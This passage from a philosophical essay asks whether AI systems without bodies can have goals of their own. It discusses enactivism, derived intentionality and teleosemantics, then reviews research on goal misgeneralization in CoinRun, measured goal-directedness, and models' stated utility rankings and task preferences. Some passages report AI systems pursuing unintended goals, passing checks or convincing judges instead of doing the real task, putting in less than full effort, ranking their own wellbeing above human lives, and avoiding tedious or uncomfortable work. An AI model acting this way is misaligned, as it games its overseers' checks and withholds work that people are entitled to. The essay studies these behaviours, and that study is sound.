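A system can learn $g$ from an environment with consistent rules, but the environment doesn't determine $v$. A saboteur could use the same logs and tools as the website agent, learn the same facts, and rank every outcome in the opposite order. A weather station's readings reliably track rain, but the station doesn't prefer dry days. Ma and Narayanan's example of how a language model acquires a ranking is training on human judgements of which answer is better, where people supply $v$.

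Step 2 is doubtful too. A chess program that learns by playing against itself ranks winning positions above losing ones, although its board is only data in the same computer. Ma and Narayanan count chess and Go as digital environments. If such a board is enough of an outside reality, grounding is very easy to get. But they also say that a reward must be grounded in real-world utility to be a requirement for intelligence, and winning a private game of chess has no such utility.

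### Survival as one more hard goal

Damasio and the enactivists trace motivation to staying alive. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". Animals need intelligence to survive because the physical world is detailed, keeps changing and responds to what they do. A digital world could have the same features, so a sufficiently complex goal in it could demand as much intelligence as survival does.

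This is a reasonable claim about intelligence, but it does not address the other side's argument about motivation. Jonas's view that eating matters to an animal does not depend on food being hard to find. A tapeworm is surrounded by food and absorbs it through its skin, yet food is as good for it as for a wolf. Factoring a very large number is much harder than anything a tapeworm does, but a computer that gives up on it loses nothing. A digital goal can therefore be as difficult as survival even if the system has nothing at stake.

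Ma and Narayanan could make better use of the bacterium that swims towards galactose it can't metabolise, since it evidently isn't aiming at survival. An enactivist would still say that nothing would be good or bad for the bacterium if it had no life to maintain.

### An agent that earns money

Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language-model agent that lives on a server and works on the internet. It keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative human sets its goals, answers its questions and does things it can't, such as getting past a website's bot detection. The agent has to come up with all the ideas. Its task is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or data processing, or build small programs and charge for access to them. It compares what each method earns, expands the best ones and looks for others.

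The agent in the example can pursue a goal through the human who transfers the money and proves her identity. A critic could say that she lends the agent a body, but locked-in patients also act mostly through other people, and we still consider their decisions their own. Unlike those patients, however, the agent doesn't decide what it wants, because the human tells it what to want.

Ma and Narayanan accept this, and class the ability to create new goals autonomously as a human property rather than a requirement of intelligence. That is odd, because cats also change their goals, as when one gives up on a mouse and goes to sleep. It also fits badly with their definition of motivation as the force that "sets goals and measures progress on them", though they may mean only that the agent sets smaller goals on the way to the one it was given, such as selling code fixes.

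Suppose the agent earns the full amount by Thursday and the human has gone on holiday. Ma and Narayanan don't say what it would do on Friday. A person would probably want the money for something, but the agent has nothing to buy. It doesn't even need the money to keep itself going, because they assume in a footnote that computing and energy are so abundant that running the agent costs practically nothing. Their example is a convincing case of goal pursuit without a physical body, but it leaves open whether such an agent could be self-directed.

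### A body inside the simulation

Some researchers accept a digital environment but want the agent to have a body in it. *Virtual Embodiment* (2016) proposes training AI through video games, because designers can make the games more complex as the agents become more sophisticated. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues describe embodiment as situated action, which can take place in a grid maze, a simulated house or a real house. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Someone who has handled all three might answer that it depends on whether she wants to throw it or eat it.

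*On the Computational Modeling of Meaning* (2023) objects that a virtual agent can't mean what people mean, because that requires a body in the world people share. On this view, the machine has to be a robot. This may be right about human language, but a system could have goals without sharing our world, just as an octopus wants crabs even though it shares very little of human life.

A simulated body gives a system a point of view in a thin sense, since what the system perceives depends on where it is and changes as it moves. *Situated Multimodal Control of a Mobile Robot* (2020), for example, describes a platform called VoxWorld that gives agents a "dynamic point-of-view" in a simulated world. A security camera on a motor also has a point of view in this sense. A body does add some limits, because an agent that goes to the kitchen cannot also watch the front door. But the website agent has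 similar limits without a simulated body. It can read some logs and not others, and while it works on the database it is not working on the checkout. A point of view in the thick sense would require some outcomes to be better for the agent than others, and neither agent's limits make them so.

Chalmers is more hopeful about virtual bodies. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), he argues that they can support cognition as physical bodies do, and he wants researchers to build systems that perceive, speak and act in rich virtual worlds. He also observes that language models often seem to lack stable goals beyond predicting text, because they can take on so many characters. One remedy he suggests is to train a system to model a single agent, for example the perception and action of one mouse. Such a system might well have steadier goals than a chatbot, but it would get them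 from the mouse its designers chose to copy.

### Virtual food

A virtual animal can hardly need virtual things if they are not real. Chalmers (2018), in *The Virtual and the Real*, argues that they are real digital objects, and that life in a virtual world can have roughly the same sort of value as life outside one. Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, reviews the five tests for reality in Chalmers's *Reality+*. Something is real if it exists, has causal powers, does not depend on anyone's mind, is roughly as it seems, or is a genuine example of its kind. Chalmers thinks a virtual can of cola passes the first four tests but isn't genuine cola. Koch objects that a man dressed as Gandalf also passes those four but is not Gandalf, and concludes that virtual objects are better understood as fictions.

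However, Koch is discussing people who visit a virtual world and have real cola at home. He grants, for the sake of argument, that digital cola would be the genuine drink for people who had always lived in a simulation, since they would never have had any other kind. A simulated fox that never leaves its simulated wood is in the same position as those people.

The same distinction helps answer an objection in Champagne's *The Virtual isn't Real* (2024), which argues that a virtual body can perceive and act but can't eat or excrete. He says he would die if his food were only ones and zeros. That is true of him, but the fox's energy is also a number, and a simulated rabbit can raise it. Champagne would answer that the rabbit doesn't really feed the fox, because the computer produces both changes. He compares virtual objects to two houses that get their electricity from the same city but don't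 power each other. But the computer raises the fox's energy because the fox has reached the rabbit, whereas one house's lights don't depend on the other's.

Juul (2019) raises a more useful doubt in *Virtual Reality* by pointing out that virtual worlds always copy their source material selectively. The designers of a virtual fox may include a number that falls over time and makes the fox look for rabbits, but they will probably leave out the muscle that a real fox breaks down for energy when it starves. A functionalist thinks they have kept the part of hunger that matters for wanting, while Damasio would think they have left it out.

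### The reset button

A researcher can also undo whatever happens to the fox. If it starves on Tuesday, she can load Monday's copy and start again. One might conclude that nothing can be at stake in a world that can be reset, since people playing a video game become careless when they know they can return to a saved point.

But the player is careless because she is outside the game, remembers the saved copy and can decide to load it, and the fox can do none of these things. If some powerful being could rewind our world, a woman whose house was on fire would still have good reason to get out, so the possibility of a reset doesn't prevent things from mattering. Champagne adds that every simulation will eventually break down, but the Earth won't last for ever either, and a goal doesn't have to be permanent.

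Resets make more difference when they are part of how a system learns. Engineers often run a simulated world thousands of times, restart it after each failure and carry the adjusted weights over to the next attempt. What ends the fox's life in one run then improves the system's performance in the next. A real fox learns nothing from starving to death, so it has to be hungry well before that happens. If the weights are the system, a single failure costs it very little. If the system is the fox in one particular run, it could lose everything, but then it isn't the thing that learns from the loss. Someone who says that a simulated animal has something at stake should say which of the two she means. (Some researchers have built simulated agents that can die for good, which removes the restart but not the designer.)

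### What surrounds a language model

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives a standard definition of an agent's environment. The environment has a state $s_t$. When the agent takes an action $a_t$, the environment changes to a new state and returns an observation $o_{t+1}$, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The state of an environment can differ from what the agent observes. If an agent deletes a file, the state changes even if nothing informative appears on the screen. So, roughly, something belongs to an agent's environment if the agent can affect it or find out about it, and if it stays as it is whether or not the agent has noticed.

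Files easily count as part of an agent's environment. Web pages do too, although reading one usually changes little, while placing an order on one changes a lot. People are also part of the environment. The operator can be asleep, change her mind or give the agent wrong information, and the agent can influence her by what it writes.

Chalmers's first virtual world was a text game, *Colossal Cave Adventure*, which he played when he was ten by typing commands to go north or fight a snake. In a FUTURES Podcast interview, *Virtual Reality is Genuine Reality w/ David Chalmers* (2022), he counts it as a basic virtual world because it was interactive and computer-generated. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) calls such worlds embodied. The agents of the simulated town Smallville, the main example in *AI Wellbeing*, also perceive and act through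 descriptions in ordinary language. It is hard to say whether these agents have virtual bodies or only receive sentences about them. So there is no sharp line between a virtual body and the plain digital environment that Ma and Narayanan think is enough.

A model without tools is a harder case. In a chat, the user is its environment, since what it writes affects what she writes next. Without a user, it has only its own earlier output, which Barandiaran and Almendros call "externalized" feedback. If $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ is the next token, then

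$$s_{t+1} = s_t\,a_t$$

which means that the new state is the old text with one token added. This fits the formal definition, but after the prompt, the text contains nothing except what the model has put there. It can sometimes correct the model, as when a long calculation gives two different answers to the same sum. It can't tell the model that the shop's server is down. A model working alone on a proof therefore has something like an environment, but one writing about a website does not have the website in its environment.

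Engineers have also started to use one language model as the environment of another. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes a method in which the agent issues a command and a second model predicts what a real computer would have shown. In the simplest version, the second model bases its predictions on a description of the computer and the history of the session. If a prediction fails to account for a file the agent deleted, the file may reappear. The agent still gets a response to every action, but Ma and Narayanan also require consistent rules, and here the rules are only as consistent as the second model's predictions.

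### Whose world is it?

An engineer defines an environment by deciding what its states are, which actions the agent has and what the agent can observe. Phenomenologists and enactivists reply that an environment defined this way is not yet a world for the system inside it. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain that for enactivists, an organism perceives its surroundings from the start in terms of what would help or threaten it. A botanist, a cow and a tick may be in the same meadow, with the same grass, warmth and smells, but only the botanist sees it as full of rare orchids.

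The reply carries some weight because Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. He and Rafiee think reinforcement learning comes closer to the enactivist view than most of AI does, because its systems gather their own data by acting. By contrast, a system that has only watched videos of traffic lights may predict green, yellow and red perfectly but have no information to rely on when a light breaks. Ma and Narayanan agree that understanding causes requires interaction. But Rafiee and Sutton do not claim that reinforcement learning gives a system everything enactivists mean by autonomy. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from where its criteria come from.

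The second question is the difficult one for the website agent because its standard comes from the operator. Rafiee and Sutton are too strict on the first question when they say that language models cannot evaluate their own output without an external signal. An agent that checks a repair uses a signal from the site, but a plumber also uses an external signal when he turns on the tap to check his work.

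*Noosemia* (2025) takes the opposite view and says that language-model agents already inhabit a "digital *Lebenswelt*", the phenomenologists' word for the world as someone lives in it. It argues that these agents enact "a world of relevance" because they act, receive feedback, revise their plans and act again. A thermostat goes through most of that loop, so the loop alone can't be enough. But the claim has some merit, because for an agent trying to repair the checkout, the failed update stands out from thousands of other log entries, and this is not just how an engineer would describe the log from outside.

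Defenders of embodiment can't dismiss the middle view merely because an engineer defined the agent's environment. Biologists also describe a bacterium's surroundings from outside, in terms of concentrations and gradients that mean nothing to the bacterium. The objection that an observer supplied the description therefore applies to organisms as much as to software. To separate the two, defenders of embodiment have to argue from need, such as the bacterium's need for sugar.

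But the log creates a problem for Ma and Narayanan. The failed update stands out because the agent already has the job of restoring the checkout. If it had been told to find the shop's best-selling mug, other entries in the same log would have stood out. The goal turns the environment into something like a world for the agent, so the goal can't have come from the environment. In this case it came from the operator. The bacterium didn't choose to swim towards galactose either, but it inherited that tendency from its ancestors rather than being instructed.

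## Does it matter that the goals were supplied by designers?

Many people think that a goal is your own if you inherit it, but not if somebody else gives it to you. On this view, the website agent only carries out what its engineers and operator want, because the engineers chose what to reward and the operator wrote the instruction.

John Searle framed this kind of objection in terms of intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. A blue line on a map, like Haugeland's road sign, is about something only because people give it that meaning, and Searle called this derived intentionality. He called the intentionality of the mapmaker's own thoughts intrinsic, where Haugeland would have called it original. If a machine's states have only derived intentionality, then the machine has goals only in the sense that people interpret its states as goals.

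People made both the map and the website agent, but only the map depends on how people continue to interpret it, so the comparison between them is weaker than it looks. If all mapmakers and readers agreed tomorrow that blue lines stand for roads, the lines would stand for roads, even though nobody had changed the map. If everyone agreed that the agent was trying to take the site down, it would still go on repairing the site. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar distinction about meaning. People who know of enriched uranium only from others still have thoughts about uranium, whatever anyone takes those thoughts to be about.

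Searle could reply that a clock's hands would also keep turning if people stopped reading the time from them. The agent's commands might likewise continue without being aimed at anything. Unlike a clock, which does not adjust to the time, the agent tries another repair when the site stays down. But the defender of machine goals still has to explain what, other than somebody's interpretation, makes those adjustments aim at a working site.

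### Evolution as a designer

Dennett answered Searle with a story about someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century. This person hibernates in a capsule and leaves a robot to move it, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans. By Searle's standard, those plans have only derived intentionality, because the robot exists to protect the sleeper. Drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins, Dennett argued that human goals would then be derived too, because natural selection built people in much the same way, as machines for preserving their genes.

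Natural selection differs from a designer because it has no purposes, so it cannot lend them to organisms the way a mapmaker lends meaning to a line by intending it to represent a river. This difference does little to support the objection that goals supplied by designers are not a system's own, because it means that purposes can arise from a process that has none. The algorithm that adjusts a network's weights has no purposes either. Engineers do, but it is not obvious why their intentions should prevent the network from having goals of its own. A collie that rounds up children is acting on its own urge, even though farmers bred collies to herd sheep.

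So the engineers may have given the agent a goal that is not just theirs. Cappelen and Dever criticise a similar mistake, the argument that because a language model completes text, it just completes text. They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player.

The parallel with evolution fits what training leaves in the weights better than it fits the operator's instruction. The operator can give the agent a different job with one sentence, but nobody can redirect a collie's urge to herd that way. The tendency to carry out instructions is the better candidate for something that belongs to the agent, in which case keeping this site up is more like an errand.

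### Functions that nobody wrote in

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that a history without purposes can produce a standard of success. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping, not by thumping. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so it counts as failing.

Training could give a network functions in a similar way. Suppose a pattern of activity in a game-playing network tends to occur when lava is ahead. If jumping at that point improves the score, training strengthens the connection between the pattern and the jump. The pattern then has the function of detecting lava, although no programmer wrote a lava detector and perhaps none knows it exists.

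But a heart has a function without wanting anything. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) is about what kind of history gives a system goals as well as functions. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's view that behaviour becomes action through learning. For example, a bird pecks at various things, finds red pellets tasty, and learns to peck at them. An internal state that correlates with red pellets now causes the pecking, and it came to do so because of that correlation. Dennett objected that evolution or a designer could set up the same connection, so it is unclear why learning should be special. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement for the sake of argument but admits that it needs more defence.

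He worries that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern in the network correlates with pandas and causes the answer "panda" because of that correlation. This passes the test, but AlexNet isn't trying to do anything. In training, it received the correct label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next.

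Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. Nobody told DQN the correct move, and its moves changed what it saw next. It learned by a version of the temporal-difference method, which passes credit back from a reward to the moves that led to it. Suppose a game gives 100 points for opening a door and nothing for picking up the key. With a discount of 0.9 per move, picking up the key just before opening the door comes to be worth

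$$0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

and the move before that 81. A system that learns in this way picks up the key because of what the key makes possible. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour, and he thinks that systems with this kind of history have goals and are agents in a minimal sense. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023), he adds that systems which use a model of their surroundings to look ahead may even act for reasons.

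By this standard, a language model's first stage of training is like AlexNet's. The training text supplies the correct next token, and the model's guess does not change what comes after it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is more like playing Atari, because an early command affects what the model sees later. If the website agent's model went through such training, it could have goals that prediction alone would not have given it. Butlin shows that a system can acquire a goal without anybody writing it in, but he does not refute definitions designed for living things, such as the enactivists' three conditions, which he sets aside.

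### The coin at the end of the level

An artificial system can also acquire a goal that nobody intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the network still steered the character competently past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

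A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin could be anywhere, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels. A program that only made random moves to the right, with some jumping, got it in 55.50%, because a character that keeps running right often bumps into the coin. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

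The reward, the designer's aim and the learned goal are three different things here. The reward was a number that the game produced when the character touched the coin. Its only role was to change the network's weights during training. The designer's aim is what somebody wanted the training to achieve. Langosco and colleagues call getting the coin the "intended objective", although they presumably hoped the agent would miss it, since they had set out to demonstrate this kind of failure. The learned goal is what the trained network steers towards, which was apparently the right-hand end.

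The reward did not fix the learned goal, since the researchers changed the goal without changing the reward. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, although the reward was still 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to make the agent seek them anywhere. A designer's aim can also leave the goal open. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which did not determine whether it should then choose a red line or a yellow gem. Given that choice, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

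So whose goal is running right? It is not the designers' in the sense of something they wanted. A critic can say that it is nobody's, just as a misprint on a map is not the map's own opinion. But a misprint doesn't steer round obstacles. Langosco and colleagues tested a way of making this difference precise in a simple grid world. They compared how well two hypotheses predicted a path $\tau$, that the system was pursuing some goal and that it was following fixed rules without pursuing anything. If the hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability that the system is pursuing a goal is

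$$p(\text{agent}\mid\tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

where $p_{\text{agt}}$ and $p_{\text{dev}}$ are the probabilities of that path on the two hypotheses. A path to the place where the goal used to be scored 0.9999, the same as a path to its new position. A system that had memorised one route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, scored about 0.07. This is evidence that a system can be goal-directed towards something its designers did not intend. It is not evidence that the system cares.

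There may not be a single learned goal, however. The CoinRun network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward to come and helped train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The claim that the network wanted to reach the wall therefore fits the critic better than the actor, even though the actor chose the moves.

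In another of their games, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them. Given more keys than it could use, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures, in a corner of the screen, of keys it already had. People also come to pursue means as ends, as misers do with money, and we don't say that a miser's greed belongs to whoever taught him to save. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to humans, who care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

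### Which goal did training select?

The coin is a problem for the historical account too. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always went together in training, so it is unclear which one training selected for. Millikan's followers will probably say the coin, because running right earned a reward only when it led to the coin. In that case, an agent that runs past the coin is malfunctioning, like a diseased heart. But we should still expect the agent to go right. Frogs raise the same difficulty. A frog snaps at small dark moving things because the ones its ancestors swallowed were often flies. We could say either that it wants flies and makes mistakes, or that it wants small dark things and usually gets them.

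It seems best to use a system's history to explain how it came to have a goal, and its behavior under changed conditions to determine which goal it has. On this view, a system's function and its goal can differ, as they do in CoinRun.

A similar difficulty affects the argument that language models' internal states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing, perhaps indirectly, and training preserved the state because it carried that information. Text carries information about the world because the people who wrote it were dealing with the world. Training a model to predict text usually isn't enough by itself, since a wrong token is a mistake about the text rather than about the world. But later training uses human judgements that partly reward truthfulness, so the model's success then depends on the facts.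 On this account, a model's states can be about the world without a camera or a body, and having both would not be enough without the right training.

However, human judges reward answers they believe, even when those answers are false. Truth and approval mostly occur together in training, as the coin and the right-hand end did, so a state could have survived because it helped the model convince the judges. An automatic check, such as whether orders go through, ties the reward more closely to the world, but an agent could learn to pass the check without repairing the site.

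In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", not matching human concepts. Goals could be alien too. "Run right" is our description, and the network may be steering by a screen feature that we have no word for. One reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, objects that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they work, and that humans judge the success in both cases. He is right that tuning does not create a mind, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, not that the model understands or acts. Even this claim is contested. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but considers the problem unsolved.

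### What depends on success now

Enactivists do not need the argument from origin, since they derive norms from a system's present organisation, not its history. Their better objection is that the agent's continued existence does not depend on whether it succeeds. Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, similarly argues that a false statement has no structural or social consequence for a language model and leads only to an adjustment of its weights. She requires errors to have consequences for a system's "persistence or goal achievement". Enactivists need the stricter requirement that errors affect persistence, since any goal-directed system will miss its goal if it makes a bad enough error.

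During training, the network's disposition to run right persisted because it earned rewards. After training, the weights are fixed, so the disposition stays just as strong however often the character falls into lava. The network's goal therefore has the right kind of history for Butlin but lacks the continuing dependence on success that enactivists require.

Suppose a surgeon secretly gives a woman a strong desire to play the cello. She wakes up, hires a cello and practises until her fingers hurt. She would have good reason to be angry if she found out, and some philosophers, such as Alfred Mele, think this kind of history makes a person less autonomous. But she is still the one who wants to play. The origin of a desire may affect how free someone is without changing whose desire it is.

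Her case is also awkward for the enactivist test, because on the first morning nothing in her life depends on the cello and the desire has no connection with her other habits. An enactivist could say that the desire is not yet her own, but she already wants to play. More plausibly, an enactivist could say that a living woman has plenty at stake, so whatever she wants is her own. But then a goal only has to belong to a system that has something at stake, even if the goal itself doesn't affect the system's survival or way of life. If that is enough, giving the website agent one real need, such as having to repair the machine it runs on, would make all its goals its own, including those unrelated to the machine.

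A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is a harder case, because he succeeds by ending his own existence. The hunger striker remains a political prisoner who does not give in while she starves, but the soldier's identity as a loyal comrade ends with his body. An enactivist can answer that he could not have gone on as the same man if he had let his friends die. This may be true of some soldiers, but others could have lived with it and would still have done what he did. Their friends' deaths would have been a loss to them because they cared about their friends, so the caring explains the stake, and not the other way round. An enactivist might add that only a creature with a life to lose could have learned to care like that. Perhaps so, but this is a claim about where the caring came from, and the advantage of the enactivist's objection was that it did not depend on origins.

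Present dependence is therefore not a good test of individual goals, but it still points to a difference between the woman and the agent. If she can't get a cello, she is disappointed, sleeps badly and snaps at her husband. When the agent fails, this affects its next few commands and perhaps its notes.

### What experiments can settle

Researchers can find out what a trained system steers towards by separating things that went together in training, as they did with the coin. To find out whether a particular internal state helps the system get there, they have to change the state and see what happens, because a network may contain readable information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Whether any part of the system lasts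 longer when the system succeeds is also a factual question.

Once we know all this, whether a goal is the system's "own" depends on what we decide "own" means. If it means that the goal explains the system's behaviour and doesn't depend on how people interpret it, then running right is the network's own goal. If it means that nobody else put the goal there, then the woman with the cello has no goal of her own, and many of the aims that parents instil in their children don't count either. If it means that the system has something to lose by failing, then the network has no goals of its own, but neither would an identical network that had come about by accident.

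## What do systems without bodies do when goals are tested?

Researchers found out what the CoinRun network was steering towards only by moving the coin. Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025) that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is an agent. Circumstances can hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table gets bad cards, and systems that work very differently inside can behave alike. Experimenters can partly overcome this problem by changing the circumstances and seeing what the system still does.

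It would be evidence that a language model has goals if it persisted when something blocked it, pursued something nobody asked for, or made consistent trade-offs, so that its choices between A and B and between B and C predicted its choice between A and C. The behaviour should also hold across different wordings and contexts, because a preference that vanishes when someone rephrases the question explains very little of what the model does. A system without a body could pass or fail any of these tests.

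### Building towers from blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has given it. A weak model that does its best scores higher on this measure than a strong one that slacks. If $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ the result of acting at random and $R_c$ the result it would get by making full use of its abilities, its goal-directedness is

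$$\frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0}$$

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm but averages only 16.8 cm. It beats random picking by 1.8 cm when it could have beaten it by 2.4 cm, so its score is 1.8 divided by 2.4, or 0.75.

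Everitt and colleagues estimated what each model could do by testing the necessary skills separately. For example, they asked only for the height of one block. They tried eight models in the spring of 2025, and all of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. The best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to using their full abilities.

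Another task tested persistence more directly. The model had to stack fifteen blocks, but the tower fell once it reached a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that had used more of their ability in the other tasks were also more likely to rebuild. Gemini 2.0 Flash did a little better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

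So these models did persist, though often without full effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short and finish quickly. The apparent lack of effort could then come from a second goal competing with the first, much as an animal saves energy while it hunts. Newer models' scores on long tasks and unfamiliar games suggest more persistence, but those scores depend on ability as well as effort.

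### Consistent rankings that do not motivate

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, chosen so that the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ came as close as possible to

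$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A model that answered by tossing a coin would go round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three. The largest models did so in less than 1%.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Its developers presumably intended neither. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models grow.

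However, the method hides one kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), six of twenty models favoured one position so strongly that, given two equally attractive questions, they would pick the one in that position at least 76% of the time. Wording may also influence a model's choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tests this with pairs of prompts that describe the same medical programme in different terms, for instance by changing the phrase "100 individuals are saved".

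A more basic worry is that these models only say what they would prefer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that language models, like people, often state preferences that don't match their behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues did ask some open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time, but they were still only saying what they would do in an imagined situation.

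Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings motivate anything. They first reproduced the earlier finding in seven models, whose fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. They then asked each model to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the researchers had taken from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models compared the entries without being told what was at stake.

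If the models had cared about the outcomes, the entries written for preferred ones should have been better. Over 8,400 pairs, the judges chose them 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other changes to the instructions did make a difference:

| Change to the instructions | How often judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
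| An added appeal to work hard | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class writer" instead of "a skilled writer" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models did better work when asked to work hard, which shows that they had room to improve and that the judges could detect the improvement. But they did no better with the prospect of saving a thousand lives than with nothing at stake. In this they resemble the patients with auto-activation deficit, who responded to instructions but not to money.

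A defender of machine goals could say that the models did not believe the sponsor was real. A woman who loves pandas might not write a better essay either if she thought the competition was a sham. But the models did write worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they were not ignoring pretend consequences altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. If a goal learned in training can be a system's own, the drop in quality looks like a real aversion, and a better candidate for a motive than anything in the rankings. The drop might also come from a partly suppressed refusal.

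We might also expect the results in the last two rows of the table if the model is playing a character, since a "world-class" essayist would write well and a morally decent one would write poorly for a bad cause. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time, so their result may not hold for those models.

### Choosing work and then having to do it

Wang and colleagues tried to make choices more realistic by having twenty models from ten companies and research groups carry out the tasks they picked. In one experiment, models chose between a task and a version twice as long, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures, or writing 40 or 80 crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious task. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. A simple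 preference for writing less can't explain the difference, because it would affect both kinds of work equally.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose between questions. Of these, 180 came from the website Quora, and a language model wrote another twenty based on the kind of thing models write when they can write anything. Almost every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the others, and all twenty models tended to avoid questions that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements. Typically, a model chose questions from its favourite category over those from its least favourite about 97% of the time. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

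When the models chose between pieces of professional work, technical and scientific jobs ranked highest and property sales ranked near the bottom. Any two models agreed less about jobs than about questions.

Economists make people live with their choices to give them a reason to choose truthfully. Wang and colleagues say that the choices have "real consequences" for the models too. But a person who has to put 160 words in alphabetical order loses time, and the critics dispute whether a model loses anything. The experiment is good evidence of what models tend to do, but much weaker evidence that the work is a burden to them.

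"Leisure" is also a generous description, because a model that readily writes about silence or memory will probably pick a question that invites it to. A language model had written the twenty questions, which gave them another advantage because the models generally preferred well-written questions.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are emergent, because companies want their products to do tedious work and have no obvious reason to train them to avoid it. This makes deliberate training an unlikely explanation, but the preferences could still come from the first stage of training, on text by people who complain about dull jobs and put them off. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same tests on models that have been through only that first stage, which Wang and colleagues could not do.

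Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presumably could. It already reports task preferences in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report models' actual choices, but along only five dimensions: how harmful, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. These are also a company's tests of its own products, so the wider study is better evidence about language models in general.

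### Ten cycles with no task

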